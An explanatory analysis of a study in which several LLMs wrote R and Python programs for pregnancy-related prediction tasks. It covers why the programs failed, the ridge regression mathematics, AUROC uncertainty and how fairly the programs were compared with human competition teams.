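The researchers report that R programs completed 14 of 16 tasks and Python programs 7 of 16, counting only the four LLMs that succeeded at least once. Across all eight LLMs, 14 of 32 attempts succeeded in R and 7 of 32 in Python, or 21 of 64 in total (33%). If each pair of bacterial tasks shared a program, 15 of 48 programs worked (31%).

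Both ways of counting are reasonable. The figure of 21 out of 64 depends on which LLMs the researchers tested, and it would have been higher if they had left out the small ones. The first set of figures is more useful to someone who already knows which LLMs are good, but it slightly overstates how well the LLMs did because the researchers chose the group after seeing the results.

The differences between the online LLMs are plausible, because three of them rank in the same order on Aider Polyglot, a test of programming exercises in several languages. Epoch AI lists scores of 60% for o3-mini, 57% for DeepSeek-R1 and 18% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. In the study, o3-mini-high completed seven of its eight attempts, DeepSeek-R1 five and Gemini four. GPT-4o also completed five.

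### Why programs failed

Some programs tried to load packages that do not exist. LLMs write code by producing plausible text, which can include made-up package names. Installing packages in advance did not solve this problem.

Other AI systems could not get the blood data from GEO, or downloaded it but could not extract the sample descriptions. GEO files contain both measurements and sample descriptions, and a program has to separate the two before it can analyze the data.

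A third kind of program referred to variables that were not in the data. An LLM that has not seen the table has to infer column names from the description it was given. If the column is called "GA_weeks" and the program uses "gestational_age" (both names are invented for this example), the program crashes, although a person looking at the table could easily find the right column.

Programs also failed to merge the measurements with the information about the samples. Laboratories often keep these in separate tables, one with thousands of measurements per sample and another with facts such as gestational age. The program has to use the identification codes to match each sample's measurements with the facts about that sample.

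Finally, some programs used the right function incorrectly when fitting the model or drawing the plot. Programs with fitting errors produced no predictions, while those that failed at plotting usually lost just one point.

These mistakes are mostly common errors in code written without seeing the data, and few involve statistics or pregnancy. AI agents may be able to correct them because they can run their code and read the error messages.

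Code that runs but reports an inflated score is more dangerous than code that crashes, because the error is harder to notice. This can happen when a program selects the most promising genes using the whole dataset and only then separates the test samples. Human researchers have often made this mistake, which is a form of data leakage. Sarwal and colleagues report that none of the four successful LLMs leaked information in this way. This may be partly because the prompt specified which samples were for training and which were for testing.

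### Why R did better than Python

In their preprint, Sarwal and colleagues attribute R's advantage to Bioconductor, a large collection of R packages for analysing biological data. Some of these packages can download a dataset from GEO and separate the measurements from the sample descriptions. They also come with worked examples of the necessary code. LLMs are trained on text of this kind, and their training data probably included many correct examples in R and fewer in Python.

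This explains the blood task well, but that task accounts for less than half of the gap:

| Task | LLMs that succeeded in R | LLMs that succeeded in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Blood | 3 | 0 |
| Placenta | 3 | 3 |
| Preterm | 4 | 2 |
| Early preterm | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 7 |

R programs completed seven more tasks than Python programs, three on blood data and four on bacterial data. The bacterial difference comes from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, whose Python programs failed on both bacterial tasks while their R programs succeeded. If each model used one Python program for both tasks, only two faulty programs produced that difference, too few to show that R is the better language for such data. The two languages had equal numbers of successes on the placenta task, and the two most accurate programs of all were in Python.

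A researcher who needed data from GEO would have been wise to ask these LLMs for R code. For data already in tidy tables, the study gives little reason to prefer either language.

### Repeating the test

LLM responses are partly random, so a single attempt may be unusually good or bad. To check for this, the researchers sent o3-mini-high the same requests three more times. Its completion rate was again 87.5%, or seven of the eight tasks.

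The researchers could compare the accuracy of the first run with the average of the three repeats on all seven tasks the AI system had first completed. This suggests that its code worked for the same seven tasks each time and failed for the blood task in Python in all four runs. If so, the failure was not random, and asking again would not have helped.

Accuracy varied more than completion across the repeats, because o3-mini-high sometimes chose a different type of prediction model or a different way of tuning it. Its first run matched the average of the repeats on five of the seven tasks, was better on one and was worse on the other. The original results therefore look fairly typical of what it could do.

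The other seven LLMs had no repeats, so the one-point difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 means very little. Sarwal and colleagues say the local LLMs might have completed some tasks if given more attempts with different settings. This is quite possible for any one of them. An LLM whose programs each had a 30% chance of working would still fail with all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). It is much less likely that all four were unlucky, because if every local LLM had that 30% chance and each program's success were independent of the others, all 24 programs would fail only about once in 5,000 experiments.

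## Results on estimating the stage of pregnancy

Sarwal and colleagues report these errors (RMSE, in weeks) for the two gestational age tasks:

| Task | Best AI-written program | Median team | Top team | Best program against top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 | Team better, p < 0.001 |
| Placenta | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 | Program better, p = 0.02 |

The p-values come from paired t-tests, which compared the size of two models' errors, ignoring sign, on each test sample. If the two placenta models were equally accurate, chance alone would, about 2% of the time, produce an average difference at least as large as the one the researchers found.

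### Blood

The errors of the best program and the median team differed by 0.02 weeks, or about three hours, which is effectively a tie. The winning team's error was 0.9 weeks smaller, or about six days. The t-test assumes that all blood samples are independent, but the women in the Detroit study gave about five each, so the real p-value is probably somewhat higher. Still, a six-day gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The winning team was also an unusually strong opponent. *Crowdsourcing assessment of maternal blood multi-omics for predicting gestational age* reports that it was clearly ahead of even the second- and third-placed teams when the organisers checked how robust the ranking was.

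Sarwal and colleagues write in their discussion that all three programs that completed the blood task had an RMSE of 5.4 weeks, so GPT-4o's missing accuracy point is almost certainly a scoring mistake.

The researchers also see a risk in this three-way tie. If many teams in a future competition relied on LLMs, they might submit the same model, and the organisers would learn less about which methods work. The human teams had tried a wide range of methods. Among the top 20 in the blood competition, many used neural networks, random forests or one of two kinds of penalised regression. Some teams ranked genes one by one, some combined them into broader signals, and others picked genes from the scientific literature. Comparing these different approaches showed that ridge regression on combined signals did best.

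### Placenta

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote Python programs that used ridge regression. Both beat the winning team by 0.12 weeks, or about 20 hours, and the median team by nearly a week and a half.

The two programs made identical predictions here too, although Sarwal and colleagues say that each used a different version of ridge regression. This is possible because ridge regression has exactly one solution for a given set of data and a given penalty, so two programs that use the same penalty make the same predictions, however they do the calculation. For example, one program might use a preset penalty while the other tries several and selects the same value.

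The programming language can't affect the accuracy of ridge regression, since the same formula gives the same answer in R and Python. Yet the R programs that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for the placenta task did not earn the accuracy point, so they must have used a different method, a different penalty or differently prepared data. Neither LLM reliably found the best approach, and a researcher who had asked only for R code would have received a less accurate model from both.

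The accuracy of o3-mini-high is less clear. The reviewers gave its placenta programs the accuracy point in both languages, and under the written rule only programs within 0.1 weeks of the best get that point. If the reviewers followed that rule literally, both programs had an RMSE of about 1.22 weeks or less, which would also beat the winning team. But Sarwal and colleagues credit only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 with beating that team. The rule is worded differently in the note under their scoring table, as "within one significant digit", so the reviewers may have rounded the errors first. They may also have compared each program with the best one in its own language.

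The winning team's average error was 0.99 weeks, about 80% of its RMSE, as expected if the errors follow a bell curve. If the same ratio holds for the AI-written programs, their average error was about 0.9 weeks. GEO lists an average error of 1.04 weeks for a clock the organisers built after the competition.

Comparing these results with the older clock that the teams were trying to improve on takes more care. *Placental epigenetic clocks* (Lee, Choufani and colleagues, 2019) gives that clock's median error as 0.96 weeks, meaning that half of the placentas had larger errors. A few very large errors barely change a median, so it is usually lower than an average. If the errors follow a bell curve, a median of 0.96 weeks corresponds to an RMSE of about 1.4 weeks. This is only a rough guide because the test placentas were different, but it suggests that the winning team and the two LLMs improved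 on the 2019 clock by more than the published figures imply.

### How ridge regression works

Ridge regression, which also won the blood competition, minimises the squared errors plus λ times the squared weights. In the placenta task, there is one weight for each methylation site. It helps to subtract the average from every measurement and from the gestational ages, so that the model only has to predict how far each placenta is above or below the average age. In matrix notation, the sum to minimise is then

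‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²

X is the table of measurements, with one row per placenta and one column per site. The list of ages is y and the list of weights is b, so Xb is the list of predictions. The double bars with a small 2 mean "square every number in the list and add up the results."

To see how the penalty divides the weight between similar sites, suppose one placenta is 3 weeks older than average and another is 3 weeks younger. Two methylation sites give identical readings, +1 in the older placenta and −1 in the younger one. Because the readings are identical, only the sum of the two sites' weights affects the predictions. Any pair of weights that adds up to 3 fits both ages perfectly, so ordinary regression doesn't determine which pair to use.

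With λ set to 2, the totals differ:

| Weights | Predictions (weeks from average) | Squared errors | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | +3 and −3 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 and 0 | +2 and −2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | +3 and −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 and 1 | +2 and −2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The lowest possible total is 6, with a weight of 1 on each site. Splitting a weight of 2 equally leaves the predictions unchanged but halves the penalty, because 1² + 1² is 2 while 2² + 0² is 4. Ridge regression therefore divides the weight equally between identical measurements. But the penalty also pulls the predictions toward the average, to 2 weeks instead of 3.

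The penalty reduces the total weight less when identical sites share it. With only one of the two sites, the best weight would be 1.5. For k identical sites, the weights add up to 6 ÷ (2 + 2/k), which is 2 for two sites, 2.73 for ten, and 2.97 for a hundred, almost the full 3. A pattern that appears in many sites therefore keeps almost all its influence, while a pattern that appears in only one site, which is more likely to be an accident of the sample, loses half.

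### Why the programs ran quickly

Sarwal and colleagues report that the AI-written placenta programs took a few hours of computer time to run, while the top three human teams' models took dozens of hours to fit. These figures exclude the time spent writing the code. The researchers did not test what caused the difference, but the mathematics of ridge regression is a likely explanation.

The best weights have an exact formula. At the lowest point of a curve the slope is zero, and applying this to the sum above gives

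Xᵀ(y − Xb) = λb

where Xᵀ is the table X turned on its side, so that its rows become columns. Rearranging gives the standard solution:

b = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

I is a table with ones along the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The small −1 means the inverse, the matrix equivalent of dividing. In the example, XᵀX is a two-by-two table with a 2 in every position. It has no inverse, which is why ordinary regression has no single answer. Adding λ changes the two diagonal entries to 4. The table then has an inverse, and the formula gives weights of 1 and 1.

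Applying this formula directly to the placenta data would take too much memory. XᵀX has a row and a column for each of the 360,000 methylation sites, so it has about 130 billion entries. At the usual eight bytes each, they would take up about a terabyte, four times what the researchers' server had.

Fortunately, the first equation offers a shortcut. Dividing both sides by λ shows that the weights must have the form b = Xᵀa, where a is a list with just one number per placenta. Putting that back into the equation gives a second formula for exactly the same weights:

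b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ y

The table to invert is now XXᵀ, which has a row and a column for every placenta. For the 1,842 public placentas, that is about 3.4 million entries, or 27 megabytes. Inverting a table takes work that grows roughly with the cube of its width, so this smaller table needs about seven million times less work. In the two-site example, a is 0.5 for the older placenta and −0.5 for the younger, and both weights are again 1.

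In the second formula, each entry in XXᵀ measures how similar two placentas' methylation patterns are. To predict the age of a new placenta, the model compares it with every placenta in the training set and adds up the results, weighted by the numbers in a. This avoids calculating how each of the 360,000 sites relates to the others.

Code written by an LLM can use this shortcut without spelling it out, because scikit-learn, a standard Python package that the winning team also used, can switch to the smaller table automatically when there are more measurements than samples. The programs almost certainly used this method or an equivalent one, since the larger table would not have fitted in the server's memory.

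The leading human teams' methods have no comparable formula. Elastic-net regression adjusts the weights repeatedly until they stop changing. Haftorn and colleagues explain that researchers usually set the strength of its penalties by cross-validation, often with ten splits of the training data. Trying 100 penalty strengths on ten splits takes 1,000 fits. A random forest grows hundreds of trees, each of which searches through many sites at every branch. The winning model also had several stages, each depending on the results of the one before.

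Ridge regression could have been much faster still. Filling in XXᵀ takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications, which a server like the researchers' could finish in minutes. Loading and preparing the data, or fitting the model repeatedly to choose λ, probably took up most of the few hours. The comparison of "hours rather than dozens of hours" is loose, because the human teams' times may also include a lot of tuning and may come from different computers.

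### Why ridge regression may have been more accurate

Sarwal and colleagues attribute the two programs' low error to "efficient implementations" of methods like ridge regression. But an efficient implementation only produces the same predictions faster, so it doesn't directly explain their accuracy. It could have helped indirectly by making it practical to keep all the methylation sites. The one study they cite in support of such methods concerns mediation models, which separate a cause's direct and indirect effects, so it provides little evidence about predicting gestational age.

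A better explanation is that information about gestational age is spread thinly over a very large number of sites. Lee and colleagues tested 441,870 sites and found that 10,827 were strongly associated with gestational age by a very strict statistical standard. Their clock used only 558 sites, only 36 of them from this group, but it was still accurate. This suggests that many different sets of sites carry much the same information. Haftorn and colleagues also note that clocks that perform equally well often have few sites in common, partly because methylation levels at different sites tend to rise and fall together.

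Averaging more measurements of the same signal reduces the noise. If each site indicated a placenta's age with an independent random error of 4 weeks, the average of four sites would be off by 2 weeks and the average of 100 by 0.4 weeks. Ridge regression works much like this average because it spreads weight across similar sites. Averaging real sites would help less, because some errors affect many sites at once. For example, a laboratory problem could shift thousands of readings in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove that shift.

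LASSO, another type of penalised regression, penalises the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares. In the two-site example, weights of 2 and 0 would then have the same penalty as weights of 1 and 1, so the penalty would not favour splitting the weight between the sites. If one site happened to fit the training data slightly better, it would get all the weight, and the model could no longer average out the noise.

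Elastic-net regression lies between the two. Slides by van Bömmel and colleagues, the runners-up in the placenta competition, give its penalty as

λ[α(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|) + ½(1 − α)(b₁² + … + bₚ²)]

Elastic net is LASSO when α is 1 and ridge regression when α is 0. The runners-up averaged out noise another way, by grouping similar sites.

Across both tasks, the models that used more measurements had smaller errors:

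| Task | Model | Measurements used | RMSE (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta | GPT-4o's ridge regression | About 350,000 sites | 1.12 |
| Placenta | Winning team | 10,433 sites | 1.24 |
| Placenta | Runners-up | A few hundred sites | About 1.3 |
| Blood | Winning team's ridge regression | 6,106 genes | 4.5 |
| Blood | Organisers' later LASSO model | 249 genes | 5.1 |

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models differ in many other ways. The winning placenta model, for example, included corrections for pregnancy complications. If those corrections partly reflected quirks of the public training data, they could have made its predictions for new placentas worse, and the number of sites would have had little effect on the result. The runners-up's figure may also measure a different kind of error.

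There is also evidence against a strong version of the argument. Haftorn and colleagues conclude that gestational age clocks need only a small subset of sites to be highly accurate. They list a cord blood clock that uses five sites and has a typical error of 4.4 days. An earlier clock with 176 sites has a typical error of 3.6 days, although the two were tested on different groups of babies. On those numbers, the extra sites reduce the error by less than a day. But the AI-written programs also beat the winning team by less than a day, so even a small benefit from extra sites could account for their lead.

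The extra sites also make a model harder to use and interpret. A model with 350,000 weights needs all of those sites measured in every new placenta, and because similar sites share the weight, its weights show little about which sites matter biologically. Even with 10,433 sites, the winners describe their model in *rplec* as large and complex, and they wrote simpler software so that other researchers could use it.

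The simplest test of this explanation would be to fit ridge regression twice on the same training placentas, once with all the sites and once with only the winning team's 10,433. If the smaller model also had an error of about 1.12 weeks, the number of sites would not be why the AI-written programs won.

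## Results on predicting preterm birth from vaginal bacteria

The best AI-written programs did about as well as the median human team on both bacterial tasks, but here the median team was barely better than guessing. Sarwal and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Task | Best AI-written program | Median team | Top team | Best program against top team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preterm | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | No clear difference, p = 0.08 |
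| Early preterm | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 | Team better, p = 0.008 |

The competition's test set had 60 women who delivered preterm and 88 who delivered at term, which makes 5,280 pairs of one preterm and one term case. A program with an AUROC of 0.57 ranks the preterm case as higher risk in about 3,010 of those pairs, compared with about 2,640 for a coin toss and about 3,590 for the winning team.

Six AI-written programs completed each task, and the top three made identical predictions. All six earned the accuracy point, so if the reviewers followed their written rule, none scored more than 0.02 below the best. So no LLM found a good method that the others missed.

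The identical predictions are a little surprising, because many suitable methods, including random forests, use random numbers. Two such programs agree exactly only if they use the same software, settings and random seed. That can easily happen with LLM-written code, because the tutorials LLMs learn from tend to use the same few seeds, such as 42 and 123. The three programs may also have used a method without randomness. Either way, their matching scores amount to one result and don't confirm each other.

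### How close the scores are to guessing

With so few women in the test set, luck could account for a good part of any score. Sarwal and colleagues show 95% confidence intervals as bars on a chart, calculated with the DeLong method, which requires every woman's predicted risk. A formula that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 gives a rough equivalent from the AUROC and the number of women alone:

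SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁n₀)

A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of preterm cases and n₀ is the number of term cases. SE is the standard error, the typical amount by which the AUROC would vary between test groups of this size. Q₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen preterm cases both rank above the same term case, and Q₂ is the chance that one preterm case ranks above two randomly chosen term cases. Hanley and McNeil approximate Q₁ as A ÷ (2 − A) and Q₂ as 2A² ÷ (1 + A).

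Every woman belongs to dozens of pairs, so one unusual sample can distort many pairs at once. The second and third terms in the brackets account for this. If all 5,280 pairs were independent, only the first term would matter, and the standard error would be just 0.007.

For the best AI-written program on the preterm task, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Q₁ = 0.57 ÷ 1.43 = 0.3986, and Q₂ = 2 × 0.57² ÷ 1.57 = 0.4139.
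2. The first term is 0.57 × 0.43 = 0.25.
3. The second is 59 × (0.3986 − 0.3249) = 4.35.
4. The third is 87 × (0.4139 − 0.3249) = 7.74.
5. The terms add up to 12.34. Dividing by 5,280 gives 0.00234, and the square root of that is a standard error of 0.0483.
6. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or 0.0947, so it runs from 0.48 to 0.66.

The early preterm task had 13 cases and 135 other women. The same formula gives these intervals for single models with the scores in the study:

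| Model | Preterm task | Early preterm task |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI-written program | 0.48 to 0.66 | 0.42 to 0.76 |
| Median team | 0.49 to 0.67 | 0.41 to 0.75 |
| Top team | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.82 to 1 |

(For the top early preterm score, the formula's upper limit is actually 1.02, which is impossible. It is only a rough guide this close to a perfect score.)

The intervals for the AI-written programs and the median team all include 0.5, so random guessing could plausibly have produced these scores. The programs may still have some predictive ability, particularly on the early preterm task, where the interval is wide enough to include the score of a moderately good model.

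The winning team's model was probably better than the best program on the preterm task, but the test was slightly too small to establish it. The gap of 0.11 and the p-value of 0.08 imply a 95% interval for the team's lead of about −0.01 to 0.23, so the result doesn't show that the program was as good as the team's model. The same gap among roughly 185 women, instead of 148, would probably have been statistically significant.

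Sarwal and colleagues may have scored a slightly different group of women, since the competition's organisers later removed 12 from the test set. If the remaining 136 had the same mix of outcomes, the interval for the preterm task would be 0.47 to 0.67, almost the same as before. The early preterm task could have changed more. If there were 13 cases and the two models' errors were independent, the formula would give a p-value of about 0.001 for the gap between the winning team and the best program. The published value is 0.008, which could mean that the test set had fewer than 13 early preterm births or that the DeLong method gave a larger standard error.

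### Why the winning score rose from 0.87 to 0.92

Sarwal and colleagues do not explain why their score for the early preterm winner is higher than the one in the original competition paper. The removal of the 12 women is a more likely cause than the original paper's averaging over 1,000 random resamplings of the test women, because such averaging barely changes an AUROC.

Removing just one of those women could have raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.92. An AUROC of 0.87 means that the model ranked about 228 of the 1,755 pairs wrongly. Suppose that one early preterm case had a lower predicted risk than 100 of the 135 women without an early preterm birth. Without her, 128 of the remaining 1,620 pairs would be ranked wrongly, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

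The winner may also have changed. The 2025 correction by Golob and colleagues lists nine authors who were not on the original paper. Seven of them are listed together, between the preterm task's runners-up and the early preterm task's original winners. They could be a team that moved up when the organisers rescored the entries, although the correction's abstract doesn't mention any change in the rankings. Even if they are, their original score can't have been higher than 0.87, so it would also have risen by about 0.05.

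### What the programs had to work with

The human teams had much more information than the AI-written programs:

| Information | AI-written programs | Preterm task's winner | Early preterm task's original winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | One table of each microbe's share | Families, genera, species, and phylotypes at two levels of detail | Phylotypes at the finest level of detail |
| Diversity measures | No | Yes | Yes |
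| Community type | No | Yes | Yes |
| Facts about the women | No | Age, race, week of sampling | Race, week of sampling |

The researchers also reduced the problem to a single time point, although many women had given several samples. If they used one sample per woman throughout, the programs had at most 1,268 training samples, while the teams had 3,578 available. The winner of the preterm task used every sample taken up to 32 weeks and weighted each by its week of collection. For a woman with samples from weeks 10, 20 and 30, the weights would be one-sixth, one-third and one-half.

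Sarwal and colleagues suggest that this simplification may have put the LLMs at a disadvantage. One problem with that explanation is that the median team had access to all the extra information and still scored only 0.58 on both tasks, so more data were not enough to produce a good model.

A good model didn't necessarily need all of the extra tables. Golob and colleagues took eight of the best models of early preterm birth, all with AUROCs above 0.8, and shuffled one table at a time between samples. If a model's predictions changed, it must have been using that table. All eight used phylotypes, and seven used diversity measures and community types. But the USF biostat team's model relied on a single phylotype table, at an intermediate level of detail, and was about as accurate as models that used many more tables.

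Some of the missing measurements were also within the LLMs' reach. The Shannon index, a common measure of diversity, needs only the microbes' shares:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is one microbe's share of the sample. A sample with two microbes at 90% and 10% has an index of 0.33, and one with four equal shares has an index of 1.39. A program could calculate this index in one line of code from the table it already had. The seven models that used diversity all relied on a different measure, which couldn't be calculated from that table alone because it also requires the bacterial family tree.

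The original early preterm winner, a random forest with default settings, is better evidence for the researchers' explanation. An LLM could easily write the same program, so the team's advantage probably came from its data. The extra samples and the week of sampling may have mattered more than the extra tables. On the preterm task, removing the week of sampling lowered the runners-up's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.60, close to the AI-written programs' 0.57, but didn't lower the winner's score.

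The simplification probably did little to hurt the LLMs' performance on the preterm task, where most teams with the full data did no better. It could have hurt their performance a lot on the early preterm task, where several teams found a much stronger pattern. Running the winning random forest on the LLMs' single table would show how much of the gap came from the data.

### How much vaginal bacteria reveal

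AUROCs just above 0.5 are normal for predicting preterm birth from vaginal bacteria. Huang, Gin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analysis reveals the vaginal microbiome is a better predictor*, combined 12 datasets covering 2,039 women, 586 of whom delivered preterm. When they trained random forests on one dataset and tested them on another, only 22% of the combinations had an AUROC above 0.6. Training on 11 datasets and testing on the twelfth helped slightly. At the genus level, this gave average AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.62 in two groups of datasets that covered different parts of the 16S gene. The AI-written programs and the median team scored in the same range.

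*Interpretable deep neural network identifies robust biomarkers for diseases with mechanistic insights* (2026) applies newer methods to the competition data and still describes the task as particularly challenging because background noise hides subtle signals.

Vaginal bacteria are weakly linked to preterm birth. Huang and colleagues found that *Lactobacillus crispatus* was less common in preterm pregnancies in 10 of the 12 datasets, while *Gardnerella* was more common in 11. Unlike other *Lactobacillus* species, *Lactobacillus iners* was associated with a higher risk, so a program that grouped the whole genus together would lose useful information.

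*Vaginal microbiome structure in pregnancy and host factors predict preterm birth* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 677 American women:

| Dominant bacteria | Women | Preterm births | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lactobacillus* other than *L. iners* | 179 | 5 | 2.8% |
| *L. iners* | 293 | 36 | 12.3% |
| Diverse mixture | 205 | 32 | 15.6% |

The rate in the last group is more than five times that in the first. But ranking the women by these three types alone gives an AUROC of only 0.63, because most women in the riskier groups also delivered at term. Even 0.63 is probably too high, because the order of risk was taken from the same women. Also, 58 of the 73 preterm births came from a single group of women in Atlanta, who may have differed from the others in ways besides their bacteria.

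Differences between studies can reverse the apparent effect of a microbe. When Huang and colleagues treated all the women as one group, *Gardnerella* seemed to protect against preterm birth. When they allowed each dataset to have its own detection rate, *Gardnerella* was associated with a higher risk. Some laboratory methods detect *Gardnerella* poorly, and it was detected in only about 10% of one dataset in which 157 of 193 women had delivered preterm. In the pooled data, that dataset alone would make preterm birth look more common where *Gardnerella* was absent.

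A program that treats a merged table as one uniform study can make the same mistake. The competition's organisers had matched the different gene sequences, but matching can't restore bacteria that a laboratory failed to detect. As a precaution, the winning preterm team dropped any microbe with fewer than five non-zero counts in any of the training studies.

The timing of a sample can matter too. Huang and colleagues found that *Lactobacillus jensenii* was associated with a lower risk of preterm birth overall, though not to a statistically significant degree. But *The Pathophysiology of Spontaneous Preterm Birth* (2026) reports that in the competition data, a closely related phylotype was associated with a higher risk when present in the second trimester. A program can't account for this difference unless its data include when each sample was taken.

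Small studies sometimes report much higher scores. Ruhle, Espinosa-Maldonado and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage-aware machine learning reveals structured clinical and vaginal microbiome patterns*, obtained an AUROC of 0.81 ± 0.11 in 43 Mexican women, 14 of whom delivered preterm. That was the best of 12 versions of their model, and it used information such as body weight as well as bacteria. They tested it only within this group and present the result as a description of the group, not as evidence that the model would work elsewhere.

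### Early and late preterm births

Vaginal bacteria predict early preterm births considerably better than late ones. Huang and colleagues compared the two in seven datasets, using the same number of cases for each so that sample size could not explain the difference. For births at 34 to 36 weeks, no model had an AUROC above 0.65, whether it was tested on its own dataset or on another. For births before 32 weeks, 21 of the 49 combinations of training and test dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.65, and seven were above 0.75. The two datasets that did not show this pattern were also the two in which preterm birth was hardest to predict overall.

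Most of the competition's training studies were also in this analysis, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. But the competition tested its models on new women and found the same pattern, which makes the pattern more convincing.

Infection probably plays a role in early births, but another reason may be that the 37-week limit is somewhat arbitrary. A baby born at 36 weeks and six days counts as preterm, while one born a day later does not, and there is little reason to expect their mothers' bacteria to differ.

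Late births dominate the preterm task. Of the 60 preterm cases in the test set, 47 delivered at 32 weeks or later. Because an AUROC is an average over pairs, a model's overall score is a weighted average of its scores for early and late cases. If a model scored 0.90 when comparing the 13 early cases with women who delivered at term, and 0.62 for the 47 late ones, its overall AUROC would be

(13 × 0.90 + 47 × 0.62) ÷ 60 = 0.68

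This matches the winning team's score, so even the best model on the preterm task may have been only slightly better than guessing for most of the preterm births.

The signal is stronger in early births, but the best AI-written programs had an AUROC only 0.02 higher on the early preterm task than on the preterm task, and the median team scored no higher. The early preterm task is the LLMs' clearest failure in the study, because at least eight human teams had built models that scored above 0.8 on it.

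## Whether the AI and human scores can be compared

Gadye writes that the scientists and the team working with AI got "the same task." Both had the same outcomes to predict, but they worked under different rules and often with different data:

| Condition | Human teams | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Up to five on the blood and bacterial tasks | One in each programming language |
| Feedback from the test set | On the blood and bacterial tasks only | None |
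| Bacterial data | Several tables and several samples per woman | One table and one time point |
| Placenta data | Methylation, plus public diagnoses that the winners used | Methylation only |
| Year of the work | 2019, 2022 and 2024 | 2025 |

### What helped the human teams

On the blood and bacterial tasks, a team could see how each attempt scored on the test set, adjust its model and keep its best result. Teams in the blood competition made an average of 3.8 submissions.

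Keeping the best of several attempts raises a score even when all the attempts are equally good. If five models differ only by luck, the best will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. On the preterm task, the standard error of one AUROC is about 0.05, but much of that error is common to models tested on the same women. If the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.03, which is a guess, the best of five would gain about 0.035. The winning team led the best AI-written program by 0.11, so this gain could explain about a third of its lead. It could explain only a small part of the 0.33 gap on the early preterm task, even if the gain were twice as large there.

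The rule matters more for the comparison with the median team, because the scores were close. On the preterm task, the median team scored 0.58 and the best program scored 0.57. Subtracting 0.035 from the team's score gives about 0.55, slightly below the program's.

The placenta competition also had a leaderboard, but it used different samples from the final test. The organiser, Gaurav Bhatti, explained in a forum thread that the leaderboard samples came from the same public studies as the training data. The test placentas all came from one centre and a fairly uniform population. A team that used the leaderboard to choose between models may therefore have tuned its model to quirks of the public studies that were absent from the test set.

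The LLMs' prompts did not mention the public diagnoses that the winning team used. Two LLMs beat that team anyway, so the extra information either helped little or did not carry over to the new placentas.

### What helped the LLMs

The people who designed the experiment already knew which methods had won the competitions and where teams had struggled. Sarwal and colleagues credit the methodology to Adi Tarca, Gaurav Bhatti, Gustavo Stolovitzky, Marina Sirota and Tomiko Oskotsky, each of whom had co-written the paper on at least one of the competitions.

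This probably influenced the choice of tasks more than the answers, because the prompts let the LLM choose the statistical method. Human entrants, too, knew what to predict and how the organisers would score their predictions.

The simplified bacterial tasks gave the LLMs less information but also removed a hard problem. Golob and colleagues explain that the human teams didn't know how many samples each woman in the test set would have, or which weeks the samples would come from. Their programs had to handle any combination. An LLM working with a single time point could treat the data as an ordinary table with one row per woman.

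Having every software package installed in advance was a smaller advantage. Teams in the bacterial competition had to bundle their programs with the necessary software in a "container" that would run on the organisers' computers. But the organisers helped them by providing an example container with a working random forest, holding seminars and answering questions on a forum.

The LLMs may also have had slightly more placenta data. The winners and the runners-up both trained on 1,742 of the 1,842 publicly available placentas, and the missing 100 were probably the leaderboard samples. Sarwal and colleagues say the LLMs trained on about 2,000, which could be either number rounded. If the AI-written programs used all 1,842, they had 6% more data. Assuming that error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the extra data would account for about 0.03 weeks of their 0.12-week lead. It could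 account for a little more because, according to Bhatti, the leaderboard samples were measured on the same type of chip as the test placentas.

The AI-written programs calculated their own scores, so each one had to load the test answers, which the human teams never had access to. Loading the answers makes data leakage easier, although the researchers found none.

### Choosing the best program

The "top LLM" on each task is the one whose program had the best score on the test set. The blood task had three working programs to choose from, and each of the others had six. A researcher with a new question couldn't choose this way, because they wouldn't have the test answers. They would have to compare the programs by cross-validation on the training set, or use the first one that ran.

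The choice of program hardly matters on three of the tasks. The three blood programs tied, and the six programs on each bacterial task had similar scores. Picking a program at random on the preterm task would still give an average AUROC of at least 0.56.

It matters much more on the placenta task, the only one where an LLM beat the winning team. Sarwal and colleagues report that only two of the six working programs did so, which means a researcher who picked one of the six at random would have had a one-in-three chance of beating the winners.

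Comparing the best AI-written program with the median team also favors the AI. At least ten of the 16 AI attempts at each task (eight LLMs in two languages) failed, so the median AI attempt produced no score. But a user who had chosen o3-mini-high and R in advance would have avoided most of this problem, because that combination completed all four tasks and earned the accuracy point on each.

The human winners' scores also benefit from selection. The preterm task drew 136 submissions by the lower of the two published counts, and each team could submit at most five, so at least 28 teams took part. If 28 equally good teams had scores that differed only by chance, with the same standard deviation of 0.03, the top score would be about 0.06 above the average. The winner's 0.68 therefore probably overstates how well its model would do on another group of women.

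### What the statistical tests support

Sarwal and colleagues compared the best program with the top team on all four tasks and counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant. If there were no real differences, four independent tests would produce at least one false positive 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125. The LLMs' win on the placenta task had a p-value of 0.02, so it would not be significant after the correction.

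However, Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms by sorting the p-values and relaxing the limit at each step, stopping at the first one that fails:

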